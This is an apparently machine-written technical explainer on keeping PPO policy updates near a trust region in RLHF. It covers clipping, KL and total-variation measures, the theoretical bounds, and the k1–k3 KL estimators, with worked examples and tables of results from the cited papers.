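# Keeping policy updates near a trust region in PPO-based RLHF

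## The RLHF training loop and the idea of a trust region

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise easily but struggle to specify, such as tone or helpfulness. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers to train a reward model, a second network that scores responses. Finally, they optimise the language model against that score with a reinforcement learning algorithm.

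Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and its close variants are the standard choice for the last step. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO's main attraction was that it needed less data, because it takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples, where older methods took one. As a result, most of those steps use text from a slightly outdated version of the model. They are reliable only while the model stays close to that version, and the trust region is the set of models that are close enough.

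### One iteration

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or piece of a word), given the prompt and the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Each iteration starts with a batch of prompts. The current policy samples responses to them, and this snapshot of the policy is then called the old policy, or behaviour policy. The training program stores the responses and the probability the old policy gave each token. The reward model scores each finished response, and the program subtracts a penalty for drift from a fixed reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model that the run started from.

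The next step is to compute the advantages, which estimate how much better each token or response did than expected. PPO normally takes the expectation from a value function, a network that learns to predict the reward still to come. Another method, now common for language models, takes less compute. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each one's score. Training should make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

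The policy changes only at this stage. The program passes over the batch one or more times (each pass is an epoch), splitting the batch into minibatches on each pass and taking one gradient step per minibatch. It then discards the batch. The updated policy becomes the next old policy and samples new responses.

In an early RLHF run, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on two million sampled responses. For the tasks of continuing text in a given style, they used batches of 1,024 responses and four epochs per batch, each with a single minibatch. That comes to about 1,950 iterations and 7,800 gradient steps.

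The policy and the old policy are identical at the first of the four steps on a batch. By the fourth, the policy has changed three times since it generated the text. Training for only one epoch does not fully remove this mismatch if the batch is split into several minibatches, because every minibatch after the first updates a policy that has already changed.

### Measuring the change

The probability ratio is the simplest comparison of the new and old policies. It is the new policy's probability of a sampled token divided by the old policy's. The ratio equals 1 for every token at the start of an iteration, and a ratio of 1.2 means the token has become 20% more likely.

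Total variation (TV) compares the whole next-token distribution. It is half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities:

TV = ½ · Σ |new(a) − old(a)|, summed over every token a in the vocabulary.

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old policy to the new is the average of log(old(a)/new(a)) over tokens a drawn from the old policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. KL is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit, and swapping the two distributions generally changes its value.

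With a vocabulary of three tokens, the old policy might assign probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the new policy 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. The update moves 0.10 of probability from the second and third tokens to the first, so TV is 0.10. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.20, 0.83 and 0.75, and the KL divergence from old to new is about 0.021 nats.

There is a useful link between the ratio and TV, which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, put at the centre of their analysis:

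TV = ½ · E|ratio − 1|, with the average taken over tokens from the old policy.

In the example, the three values of |ratio − 1| are 0.20, 0.17 and 0.25. Their average, weighted by the old probabilities, is 0.20, and half of that is 0.10. A training program already has the ratio for every sampled token, so it can estimate TV at each position with almost no extra computation. But the estimate is noisy because it uses only one token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

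Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ ½ · KL, connects the other pair of measures, so a cap on KL also caps TV. In the example, it bounds TV at 0.103, close to the true value of 0.100, but the bound can also be very loose. If a token falls from a probability of 0.01 to one in ten billion and the rest of the vocabulary absorbs the difference, TV is only 0.01, while KL is about 0.17 nats and Pinsker allows a TV of up to 0.3. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this looseness appears when the change is concentrated on a few tokens, and they keep separate TV and KL bounds for that reason. Since TV is the same in both directions, Pinsker's inequality holds for KL in either direction, and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this to reverse the usual order.

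### Why a used batch misleads

The aim of training is a policy with a higher average reward on the text that it writes itself. The batch holds only text that the old policy wrote. PPO and its relatives get around this with a surrogate objective:

L(new) = average over the old policy's responses of Σ ratio · advantage, summed over the tokens.

The ratio corrects for the new policy being more or less likely to pick the sampled token. It does not correct for the rest of the response, although the new policy would also write different text before and after that token. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, stress that the surrogate has the same value and slope as the true objective at the old policy. A small enough step that raises the surrogate therefore also raises the true objective, but the slope alone does not determine how small the step must be.

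As a toy example of this failure, suppose that every response has two sentences, each treated as one token. The reward model gives +1 if exactly one sentence contains a caveat, 0 if both do and −1 if neither does. The old policy adds a caveat to each sentence independently with probability 0.5, so its average reward is 0.25. In a batch sampled from this policy, responses without caveats get the lowest reward, so the surrogate increases as the new policy makes caveats more likely.

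If the probability rises to 0.6, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.10, which is close to the real gain of 0.07. If it rises to 0.9, the surrogate predicts a gain of 0.40, but the average reward falls by 0.08. The new policy writes two caveats in 81% of its responses, compared with 25% of the responses in the batch. Continuing to maximise the surrogate produces a policy that puts a caveat in every sentence, with a predicted gain of 0.50 and a reward of zero.

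Gradient ascent makes this worse than ordinary estimation error because it moves towards policies with a high surrogate, including those whose surrogate is high only by mistake. Repeated steps on the same few hundred responses also fit the noise in their advantages. Longer responses add to the problem. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a change at an early token alters the context of every later one, so the same shift does more damage at the start of a response than near its end.

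Schulman and colleagues warned in the PPO paper that repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient loss often lead to "destructively large policy updates". They also tested the surrogate objective without clipping or a KL penalty on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, this version averaged −0.39, because on one task it ended far below random. Every setting with clipping or a KL penalty averaged between 0.62 and 0.82.

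In a more recent test on language models, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. They used batches of 512 responses and took four gradient steps on each batch. Both methods without a trust region eventually collapsed, while versions with a limit on divergence reached nearly perfect training reward. This is good evidence that low learning rates do not make a trust region redundant. It is weaker evidence about batch reuse in particular, because the program that generated text and the program that computed gradients gave slightly different probabilities even with identical weights, and the team chose low-precision arithmetic to expose such instabilities.

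### The constrained problem and its guarantee

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the method of the 2015 paper, meets the problem head-on:

maximise L(new), subject to average KL(old ‖ new) ≤ δ.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) defines the trust region as the set of policies whose average KL divergence from the current policy is at most δ, so δ limits how far one update may move the policy.

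The constraint is based on a theorem. Schulman and colleagues proved that the new policy's true performance is at least the surrogate minus a constant times the largest KL divergence in any state (for a language model, a state is a prompt plus a partial response). Assuming exact advantages, an algorithm that maximised this lower bound at every iteration would never make the policy worse, but its steps would be tiny because the constant is so large. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint, which permits larger steps, and then replaced the maximum KL divergence with the average, because a separate constraint for every state is impractical.

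The second swap weakens the constraint, because a small average divergence does not guarantee a small maximum. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single rare context that occurs with probability p and has a divergence of 1 nat, while the divergence is zero everywhere else. The average is then p, which can be arbitrarily small, but the maximum stays at 1 nat. TRPO still improved steadily in its original experiments.

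The constant in the 2015 theorem also assumes that later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and it becomes infinite without such discounting. Language-model training normally has none. Qi and colleagues therefore derived a version for responses of at most T tokens:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ L′(new) − 2ξT(T−1) · TV²

Here J is the average reward, L′ is the surrogate written as a predicted gain, ξ is the largest absolute reward, and TV is the largest total variation between the two policies in any context.

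The surrogate's error comes from omitting, at each position t, the product of the change at that token and the change in the distribution of all the tokens after it. The average size of the first change is at most 2·TV, and that of the second is at most 2(T−t)·TV, because each of the T−t remaining tokens can add up to 2·TV. Multiplying these bounds, summing over positions and scaling by the largest reward, ξ, gives the error term 2ξT(T−1)·TV².

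The bound is informative with two tokens. In the caveat example, the step to 0.6 has a TV of 0.1 and an error term of 0.04, so the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.06 (the true gain was 0.07). The step to 0.9 has a TV of 0.4 and an error term of 0.64, which exceeds the predicted gain, so the theorem does not rule out the loss that occurred.

For a response of ordinary length, with T = 500, ξ = 1 and a maximum TV of 0.01, the term is 2 × 500 × 499 × 0.0001, or about 50. Average rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2, so a guarantee that the new policy will lose no more than 50 is useless. Bringing the term down to 0.1 would require a TV of no more than roughly 0.00045 in every context. The method that Qi and colleagues propose in the same paper blocks updates only once its estimate of TV at a token passes 0.15 or 0.2, which is hundreds of times larger.

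Tighter bounds exist, but they are still loose. Qi and colleagues prove a second bound, whose error term is 4ξ times the average summed TV along a response. It grows with T instead of T², but at 0.01 per token over 500 tokens it still comes to 20. Li and colleagues considered a longer response of 4,096 tokens, with a maximum KL of 0.0001 per token and rewards between 0 and 1. The classical bound allowed an error of 1,677. Their tightest bound reduced this to 8.2, or 4.1 with direct measurements of TV, but even the lower figure is about four times the largest possible reward.

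Practical methods approximate a trust region but do not keep its guarantee. TRPO needs second-order information about the objective, which is hard to obtain for large models, and PPO replaces the constraint with a clipped objective that only stops rewarding large ratios. Mao and colleagues call the trust-region rules in language-model training "heuristic approximations" of the constrained update, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) states that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region. An update without a useful guarantee is not necessarily bad, because the bounds describe the worst case and most updates are far from it. The theory still provides a rule of thumb that, for small changes, the possible error grows with the square of the distance and gets worse with length, but the thresholds have to come from experiment.

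### Old policy and reference model

Everything so far concerns the distance from the old policy. RLHF also involves the distance from the reference model, and the two are easy to confuse, partly because people write both as "KL". The PPO paper and Ziegler and colleagues both describe an adaptive KL penalty, but the penalties serve different purposes, since the first measures distance from the old policy and the second measures distance from the reference model.

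Within each iteration, the policy has to stay close to the old policy because the gradient is estimated from the old policy's samples. This distance returns to zero when the program draws a new batch. The distance from the reference model is limited over the whole run and never resets, because the reference model stays fixed. Ziegler and colleagues give several reasons for penalising this second distance, including that the reward model is valid only for roughly the kind of text it was trained on. In some of their runs, they steered the distance towards a target of 8 nats per response.

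Even a perfectly enforced limit on each update can let the policy drift far from the reference model over many iterations. Suppose that in some context a token has a probability of 0.01 under the reference model, and that each iteration makes it 2% more likely. No single iteration changes the policy there by more than about 0.01 in TV. After 200 iterations, though, the token's probability is 0.52, and the policy is about 1.7 nats from the reference model at that one position. Ziegler and colleagues used around ten times as many iterations in their runs.

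A policy can also stay close to the reference while changing too much in a single iteration. Suppose a token has probability 0.5 under the reference, 0.4 under the old policy and 0.6 under the new policy. Both policies are within 0.1 of the reference in TV and about 0.02 nats from it in KL. But the policy has moved 0.2 in TV in one iteration, the KL divergence from old to new is four times as large at 0.08 nats, and the ratio is 1.5. A policy can swing back and forth like this for a whole run, following unreliable gradients while staying within its limit on divergence from the reference.

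So a run needs some control over each distance. The table lists the main ones and the distance on which each acts.

| Control | What it does | Distance it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped objective | Stops rewarding changes that push a sampled token's ratio out of an interval | Old policy |
| Approximate KL and clip fraction | Measure movement during the iteration | Old policy |
| Early stopping | Ends the passes over a batch | Old policy |
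| Divergence penalty in the loss | Makes movement within an iteration costly | Old policy |
| Divergence penalty in the reward | Makes drift over the run costly | Reference model |
| Gradient clipping, lower learning rate | Shrink the change in the model's weights | Neither directly |
| Masks on tokens, sequences or batches | Drop samples on which the policy has moved too far | Old policy |

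## What the clipped objective limits and what it leaves free

The clipped objective is the only control in the table above that belongs to the standard PPO loss itself. It modifies the surrogate one token at a time:

L_clip(new) = average over the sampled tokens of min(ratio · advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · advantage)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε, where ε is the clip range. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues suggest 0.2, which gives an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The clipped objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it is never higher than the surrogate.

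The clipped objective only determines which tokens contribute to the next gradient. It does not limit how far the policy can move, so the policy can finish an iteration far outside the clipping interval. But people often summarise it as such a limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, states that each update "changes the policy by at most ±20%".

### When the gradient is zero

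Inside the interval, the two arguments of the min are equal, and the token contributes the ordinary gradient:

advantage · ratio · ∇log new(token)

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the ratio here both scales a token's gradient and determines whether the token contributes at all. The table shows the effect of a token's own gradient for ε = 0.2.

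| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Raises the token's probability | Raises the token's probability | Zero |
| Negative advantage | Zero | Lowers the token's probability | Lowers the token's probability |

If a token has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.5, its clipped objective is min(1.5, 1.2) = 1.2, which is a constant, so its gradient is zero. If the advantage is −1 and the ratio is 0.5, the objective is min(−0.5, −0.8) = −0.8, again a constant. In both cases the token's probability has already moved more than 20% in the direction indicated by its advantage.

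The gradient remains when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. With an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 0.7, the min selects the unclipped 0.7 over the clipped 0.8, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability back up. With the clipped term alone, the token would contribute a constant 0.8 and no gradient to correct the mistake. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tested PPO without the min on simulated robots, and it failed on every task.

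The clip limits how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability, but not how much it can lose. If a token with a negative advantage reaches a probability ratio of 10, it contributes ten times the gradient it would at a ratio of 1. That gradient correctly lowers the token's probability, but it can be large enough to disturb the rest of the policy.

### The first step escapes the clip

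At the start of an iteration, every ratio is exactly 1, as long as the sampler and trainer (the programs that generate responses and compute gradients) assign the same probabilities. No token is outside the clip interval, so the first gradient is the same as without clipping. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) concludes that the size of the first step depends on the slope of the surrogate and on the optimiser, not on the clip range.

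A single step can overshoot the clip limit. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.01, and the first step raises its logit (the raw score the network converts into a probability) by 1 while the other logits stay the same. The token's probability rises to about 0.027, so its ratio is about 2.7. The clip then removes this token's contribution to the second step, but its ratio is already far above the limit of 1.2.

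Clipping does nothing in a run that takes one gradient step per batch, because the program discards the batch before any ratio in it can trigger the clip. Changing ε would therefore not alter the training. In the setup of Ziegler and colleagues, which takes four steps per batch, the clip can act on only the last three.

### A zero gradient does not pull a token back

*ppo clipping*, a set of notes from the University of Texas, points out that when a token's advantage is positive, every ratio from 1 + ε upwards maximises its term in the objective equally well. With ε = 0.2, a ratio of 50 scores the same as a ratio of 1.2. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, a documentation page for people learning the method, warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one, and its implementation adds early stopping for that reason.

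A token whose ratio is already outside the clip range can also move further out, because the same weights compute the probabilities of all tokens. Suppose several good responses begin with "Sure", and the token's ratio is 1.25 after one prompt and 1.10 after another. Clipping removes the gradient from the first occurrence but not the second. The remaining gradient raises the probability of "Sure" after the second prompt, and probably after the first as well.

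Wang and colleagues proved a condition under which a clipped token's ratio moves further outside the clip range. A small gradient step changes the ratio by the step size times the inner product of the whole objective's gradient and the ratio's gradient. If this inner product has the same sign as the advantage, the ratio moves further out. Across a million samples from simulated control tasks, they found that this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task. Optimisers with momentum make this movement more likely, because they keep applying a share of earlier gradients after clipping has removed the current one.

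On three of the tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the clip range at the end of an iteration, and the maximum ratio exceeded 4 on all of them. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) also tracked the spread of ratios, using a simulated four-legged robot.

One remedy, which Wang and colleagues call a rollback, is to reverse the objective's slope outside the interval. For a token with an advantage of +1, the objective then falls by 0.3 for each unit that the ratio rises above 1.2. A ratio of 1.5 gives a value of 1.11, less than the 1.20 at the edge, so the token's own gradient moves the ratio back toward the interval. Rollback left far fewer ratios outside the interval and improved rewards on four of six robot tasks, but made little difference on Atari games. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) also changes the loss to keep ratios closer to the interval, and reports better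 results than PPO, particularly with large networks.

### Why a bounded ratio does not bound the divergence

Even a perfectly enforced limit on the ratio would not be a trust region. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with two tokens, one the old policy almost always picks and one it almost never picks. The KL divergences in the table are calculated as if the vocabulary had only two outcomes, the token in question and everything else, so each is a lower bound on the full divergence.

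| | Dominant token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| New probability | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Ratio | 0.808 | 100 |
| Change in probability | 0.19 | 0.0099 |
| Two-outcome KL, old to new | 0.181 nats | 0.0095 nats |
| Does clipping at 0.2 act? | No | Only if the advantage is positive |

The change to the dominant token moves about 19 times as much probability as the change to the rare one and produces about 19 times the KL divergence, but the clip acts only on the rare token.

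A fixed interval for the ratio lets each token's probability move in proportion to its old value. With a clip range of 0.2, a token at 0.99 can fall by 0.198 before the clip acts, while a token at 0.0001 can rise by only 0.00002. If each iteration stopped exactly at the edge of the interval, the rare token would need about 26 iterations to reach 0.01. The upper limit never applies to a token whose old probability is above 0.833, because its ratio would stay below 1.2 even if its probability rose to 1. Wang and colleagues note that the interval therefore favours actions that were already likely under the old policy, and can trap a policy that starts out with high probability on the wrong actions.

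The ratio also covers only the token that the old policy sampled. Wang and colleagues prove that, with three or more possible actions, the KL divergence can be infinite while the sampled action's ratio stays inside the clipping interval. Suppose the old policy assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three tokens and samples the first. If the new policy assigns 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the sampled token's ratio is 1, but the KL divergence from old to new is infinite because the third token has become impossible. A language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero, but if the third token's probability falls to one in a million, the divergence is still about 2.3 nats.

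If every token in the vocabulary had a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2, TV could not exceed 0.1 (half of the largest possible |ratio − 1|), and KL could not exceed log(1/0.8), or about 0.22 nats. In the example of the dominant token, the total probability of the other tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.20, so at least one of them must have a ratio of 20 or more. The program would compute that ratio only if the batch contained that token in the same context, and most partial responses occur just once in a batch.

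The clip range still influences how far the policy typically moves. For small changes, KL is roughly half the average squared deviation of the ratio from 1. If every ratio were 0.2 away from 1, KL would be about 0.02 nats. Schulman and colleagues measured a divergence of about that size after the first PPO iteration on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A KL of 0.02 nats is a reasonable guide to what ε = 0.2 tends to produce when training goes well, but the objective doesn't enforce it.

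### What the robot experiments measured

Schulman and colleagues compared clipping with KL penalties on seven simulated robot tasks. The penalty versions subtract a term from the surrogate objective equal to β times the KL divergence between the old and new policies. β is either fixed or adjusted after every iteration to reach a target divergence. They trained each version three times per task for one million time steps, then averaged the scaled rewards from the last 100 episodes over the 21 runs.

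| Control | Average score by setting |
|---|---|
| None | −0.39 |
| Clipping | 0.76 (ε = 0.1), 0.82 (ε = 0.2), 0.70 (ε = 0.3) |
| Adaptive KL penalty | 0.68 (target 0.003), 0.74 (target 0.01), 0.71 (target 0.03) |
| Fixed KL penalty | 0.62 (β = 0.3), 0.71 (β = 1), 0.72 (β = 3), 0.69 (β = 10) |

The best clipped version scored 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the best adaptive penalty and 0.72 for the best fixed one. These gaps are smaller than the difference in score between clip ranges of 0.2 and 0.3, and the paper gives no error bars, so the table is only moderate evidence that clipping was the best of the controls.

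Engstrom and colleagues questioned whether clipping explains PPO's performance. The widely used OpenAI implementation of PPO contained nine additional choices that the original paper mentioned only in passing or not at all, including reward scaling, a special initialisation of the network, a falling learning rate and a cap on the gradient norm. To separate the effects of these additions from that of clipping, the team compared standard PPO with a version that had clipping but none of the additions, and with another that removed only the clipping. They also ran TRPO with and without the additions, and trained at least 80 agents for each estimate. The table gives average rewards.

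| Method | Control on the update | Extras | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Clipping | Standard set | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO, stripped | Clipping | None | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO, no clipping | None | Tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | KL constraint | None | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with extras | KL constraint | Tuned | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The extras improved PPO by 557, 371 and 132 points on the three tasks. Without them, PPO and TRPO scored within 100 points of each other on every task, so the extras account for most of PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO. The choice of algorithm did matter on Humanoid, where TRPO with the extras beat standard PPO by 224 points.

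The team also measured how far each method moved the policy on Humanoid. The maximum ratio repeatedly exceeded 1 + ε for both versions of PPO, but the mean KL divergence stayed under control, judged against TRPO's limit of 0.07 nats. Both can be true because the maximum ratio depends on the single most extreme of about 2,000 sampled actions, while the mean KL averages over the whole batch. The extras also changed how the mean KL developed during training. It rose throughout in stripped PPO, but in standard PPO it peaked about halfway and then fell. Both versions used the same clipped objective, so something other than the clip must have caused this difference.

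It is less clear that clipping is unnecessary. Engstrom and colleagues found that the version without clipping beat stripped PPO on every task, but it also had the extras that stripped PPO lacked. It did clearly worse than standard PPO on Walker2d, slightly worse on Hopper and about equally well on Humanoid. Its tuned learning rates were also 5 to 7.5 times lower than standard PPO's.

Wang and colleagues got the opposite result. When they removed the clip or widened its range to 0.6, the largest ratios and KL divergences grew sharply, and both versions failed on all of their robot tasks. They concluded that clipping is indispensable, even though it does not keep the ratios inside the interval. The results probably differ because small steps can limit the ratios much as clipping does. With a low enough learning rate, few ratios leave the interval and the clip adds little, but at ordinary learning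 rates removing it is harmful. Neither team varied the learning rate and the clip together in a way that would settle this.

### Clipping written as a KL penalty

A more recent result brings clipping and penalties formally together. Colletti and Holzinger (2026), in *KLip-PPO*, give every sampled token its own penalty coefficient β and replace its term in the surrogate with

ratio · advantage + β · log new(token).

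The second part is a KL penalty in disguise. Only the −log new(token) part of KL(old ‖ new) depends on the new policy, so subtracting β times this divergence has the same effect on the gradient as adding β · log new(token). The gradient of the whole expression is

(ratio · advantage + β) · ∇log new(token).

Now set β to −ratio · advantage for every token on which the clip acts, and to zero for all others. The bracket becomes zero on exactly the tokens where the clipped gradient is zero, so the two gradients are identical at every step. (The program computes β from the current policy and then treats it as a constant, and the identity excludes ratios that lie exactly on the edge of the interval.)

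The clipped objective resembles an ordinary KL penalty only to a limited extent. An ordinary penalty has a positive β and pushes up the probability of every sampled token, but here β is negative for clipped tokens with a positive advantage. If such a token has an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.5, β is −1.5, which cancels the upward gradient of 1.5 without pushing the probability back down. The token's probability can still drift, and the divergence can still become infinite in the three-token example. Any rule that zeroes the gradient of selected tokens can be written as a penalty in this way, so the identity provides no new guarantee about the size of an update.

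The usual penalties apply one coefficient to the whole batch, so a value large enough to restrain the few samples that have moved too far also holds back the many that have barely moved. Clipping sets the strength separately for each sample. This strength could also be made to rise gradually near the edge of the clipping interval or to depend on a token's position in the response.

In the experiments, clipping and its KL equivalent reached identical average returns on all seven tasks, as expected, since the two are algebraically equivalent. On Ant, a four-legged robot, clipping reached an average return of 2,193, compared with 159 for an adaptive single-coefficient penalty and 16 for a fixed one. On Humanoid, the figures were 660, 553 and 342. The penalties did about as well as clipping on the other five tasks, and sometimes better. Colletti and Holzinger chose the penalty settings on three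 of the easier tasks and then used them on Ant and Humanoid. The large gaps there suggest that a clip range of 0.2 needs less retuning than a penalty coefficient, but they don't show how a penalty tuned on those robots would perform.

### What carries over to language models

The algebra applies to any policy, including a language model. Clipping does not affect the first step, the objective does not pull a clipped token back towards its old probability, and a sampled token's ratio does not constrain how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens in the vocabulary.

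The scores are a much weaker guide to RLHF. Colletti and Holzinger trained small networks, with two layers of 64 units, and took 320 gradient steps on each batch (ten epochs of 32 minibatches). Ziegler and colleagues took four steps per batch. With so few steps, the clip has fewer chances to take effect, and the unclipped first step makes up more of the total movement. A typical learning rate for the robots was also 0.0003, about 300 times the 0.000001 that Qi and colleagues give as a common value for language models.

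The kind of action also matters. The simulated robots mostly choose continuous motor commands from a bell-shaped distribution, with two dimensions in the simplest tasks and 17 in Humanoid. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, and in many contexts it assigns almost all of the probability to one of them. Qi and colleagues argue that a single sampled ratio may adequately approximate the divergence when there are few actions, but not when there is a long tail of rare tokens. Even within robotics and games, the ranking of methods may depend on the distribution. Colletti and Holzinger cite a 2020 study by Hsu and colleagues in which KL-penalised PPO matched or beat clipping outside the usual combination of these robot tasks and bell-shaped policies.

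Direct evidence from language models supports one half of the two-token argument, the claim that clipping holds rare tokens back too much. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a clipping interval from 0.8 to 1.28, and found that most of the clipped tokens had an old probability below 0.15. Removing both limits for tokens with an old probability below 0.1 made the reward rise substantially faster and gave the best results. Removing only the upper limit brought no significant gain. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the policy's choices later became too uniform and the reward dropped. The experiment kept the limits on likelier tokens, so it does not test the other half of the argument, that clipping lets dominant tokens move too far.

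## Measuring how far an update has moved the policy

Clipping does not limit how far the policy moves during an iteration, so training programs also measure the movement, usually as the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one. They estimate it from the sampled tokens, rarely calculating it in full, and usually log the result as "approximate KL".

### Why programs estimate the divergence

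Computing the exact KL divergence over whole responses is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible response. At a single position, the sum runs only over the vocabulary. The trainer already computes the new policy's probability of every token there, but it also needs the old policy's probabilities, and storing them takes a lot of memory.

With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, storing the old policy's full distributions for a batch of 1,024 responses of 24 tokens each takes 1.2 billion numbers, or 4.9 gigabytes at four bytes per number. Storing only the log-probabilities of the sampled tokens takes 98 kilobytes. With responses of 4,096 tokens, the full distributions would need about 840 gigabytes. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, adds that storing only the sampled log-probabilities simplifies the code and is reasonable when KL is just a diagnostic.

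### Three estimators

Schulman's post compares three estimators, now generally called k1, k2 and k3. With r for the probability ratio of a sampled token (new over old), they are:

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ · (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

The program computes one of these for every sampled token and takes the average.

k1 comes straight from the definition, since KL(old ‖ new) is the average of log(old/new) over tokens from the old policy. It is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many batches. But it is also noisy. Its value is negative for every token that has become more likely, and the true KL is a small difference between large positive and negative contributions.

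k2 relies on the fact that the ratio averages exactly 1 over the old policy's tokens, because the new probabilities sum to 1. Writing the ratio as e^x, with x = log r, and expanding gives 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 and so on. The average of everything after the 1 must be zero, so the average of −x, which is the KL divergence, equals the average of x²/2 plus smaller terms. k2 keeps only x²/2. It is never negative and is nearly correct when the two policies are close, but it becomes biased as they move apart.

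k3 adds r − 1 to k1. This term averages zero, so k3 is unbiased too, and it tends to be high when k1 is low, which cancels much of the noise. Any multiple of r − 1 would leave the estimator unbiased. The best multiple is hard to calculate, and Schulman chose 1 because log r is never greater than r − 1, so k3 can't be negative.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions whose exact KL divergence is known. The table gives each estimator's bias and the standard deviation of a single sample, both divided by the true KL.

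| Estimator | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Standard deviation, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.2% | 1.42 | 25% | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

Averaging n independent samples divides the standard deviation by √n. At a true KL of 0.005, k1 needs about 40,000 samples to reduce the standard deviation of the average to 10% of the true value, and k3 needs about 200. At a true KL of 0.5, k1 needs 400 and k3 needs about 290, so k3 has little advantage.

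k3 can even be noisier than k1 when a few ratios are very large. In the earlier example of a dominant token, its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, and the other tokens together rise from 0.01 to 0.20, a ratio of 20 if they count as a single outcome. The true KL is 0.181 nats. For the dominant token, k3 is only 0.02, but for the others it is 16. A small batch with none of the rare tokens therefore gives a reading of 0.02, about a ninth of the true value, and a batch with a few too many gives a reading that is far too high. The standard deviation per token is 1.6 for k3 and 0.32 for k1.

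### A worked example

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of Ziegler and colleagues' code, gives old and new log-probabilities for the three tokens of ", he would" after the prompt "usually". The old values come from GPT-2, and the new ones illustrate what a gradient step might do.

| | "," | "he" | "would" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old log-probability | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 | |
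| New log-probability | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 | |
| Ratio | 0.718 | 0.958 | 1.887 | 1.188 |
| k1 | 0.332 | 0.043 | −0.635 | −0.087 |
| k2 | 0.055 | 0.001 | 0.202 | 0.086 |
| k3 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.252 | 0.101 |

The mean of k1 is negative because "would" became 89% more likely, which outweighs the drop in probability of the other two tokens. An estimate of KL divergence can be negative even though the true value cannot. The standard error is about 0.29, more than three times the size of the mean.

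The closeness of the two positive estimates doesn't show that they are accurate. The old policy gave these tokens probabilities of 3.6%, 0.7% and 2.1%, so the example leaves out at least 96% of the probability at every position. The true KL depends on how the rest of the vocabulary changed, which can't be determined from three tokens. If the rest kept its relative proportions, the true KL would average only 0.0024 nats, about one fortieth of k3. If it changed a lot, the true KL could be far above 0.101.

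### When negative readings are a warning

Occasional negative values of k1 are normal. For the bell curves with a true KL of 0.005, the mean of k1 is negative about 31% of the time over 100 samples and about 6% over 1,000. A mean that stays negative over many large batches has some cause other than sampling noise.

A negative KL estimate may simply be the result of a sign error. Averaging log(new/old) over tokens sampled from the old policy estimates minus the KL divergence, so the result tends to be negative. The same formula is correct for tokens sampled from the new policy. Hugging Face's reproduction uses it for its penalty, subtracting the reference model's log-probability from the current policy's, because the current policy generated the text.

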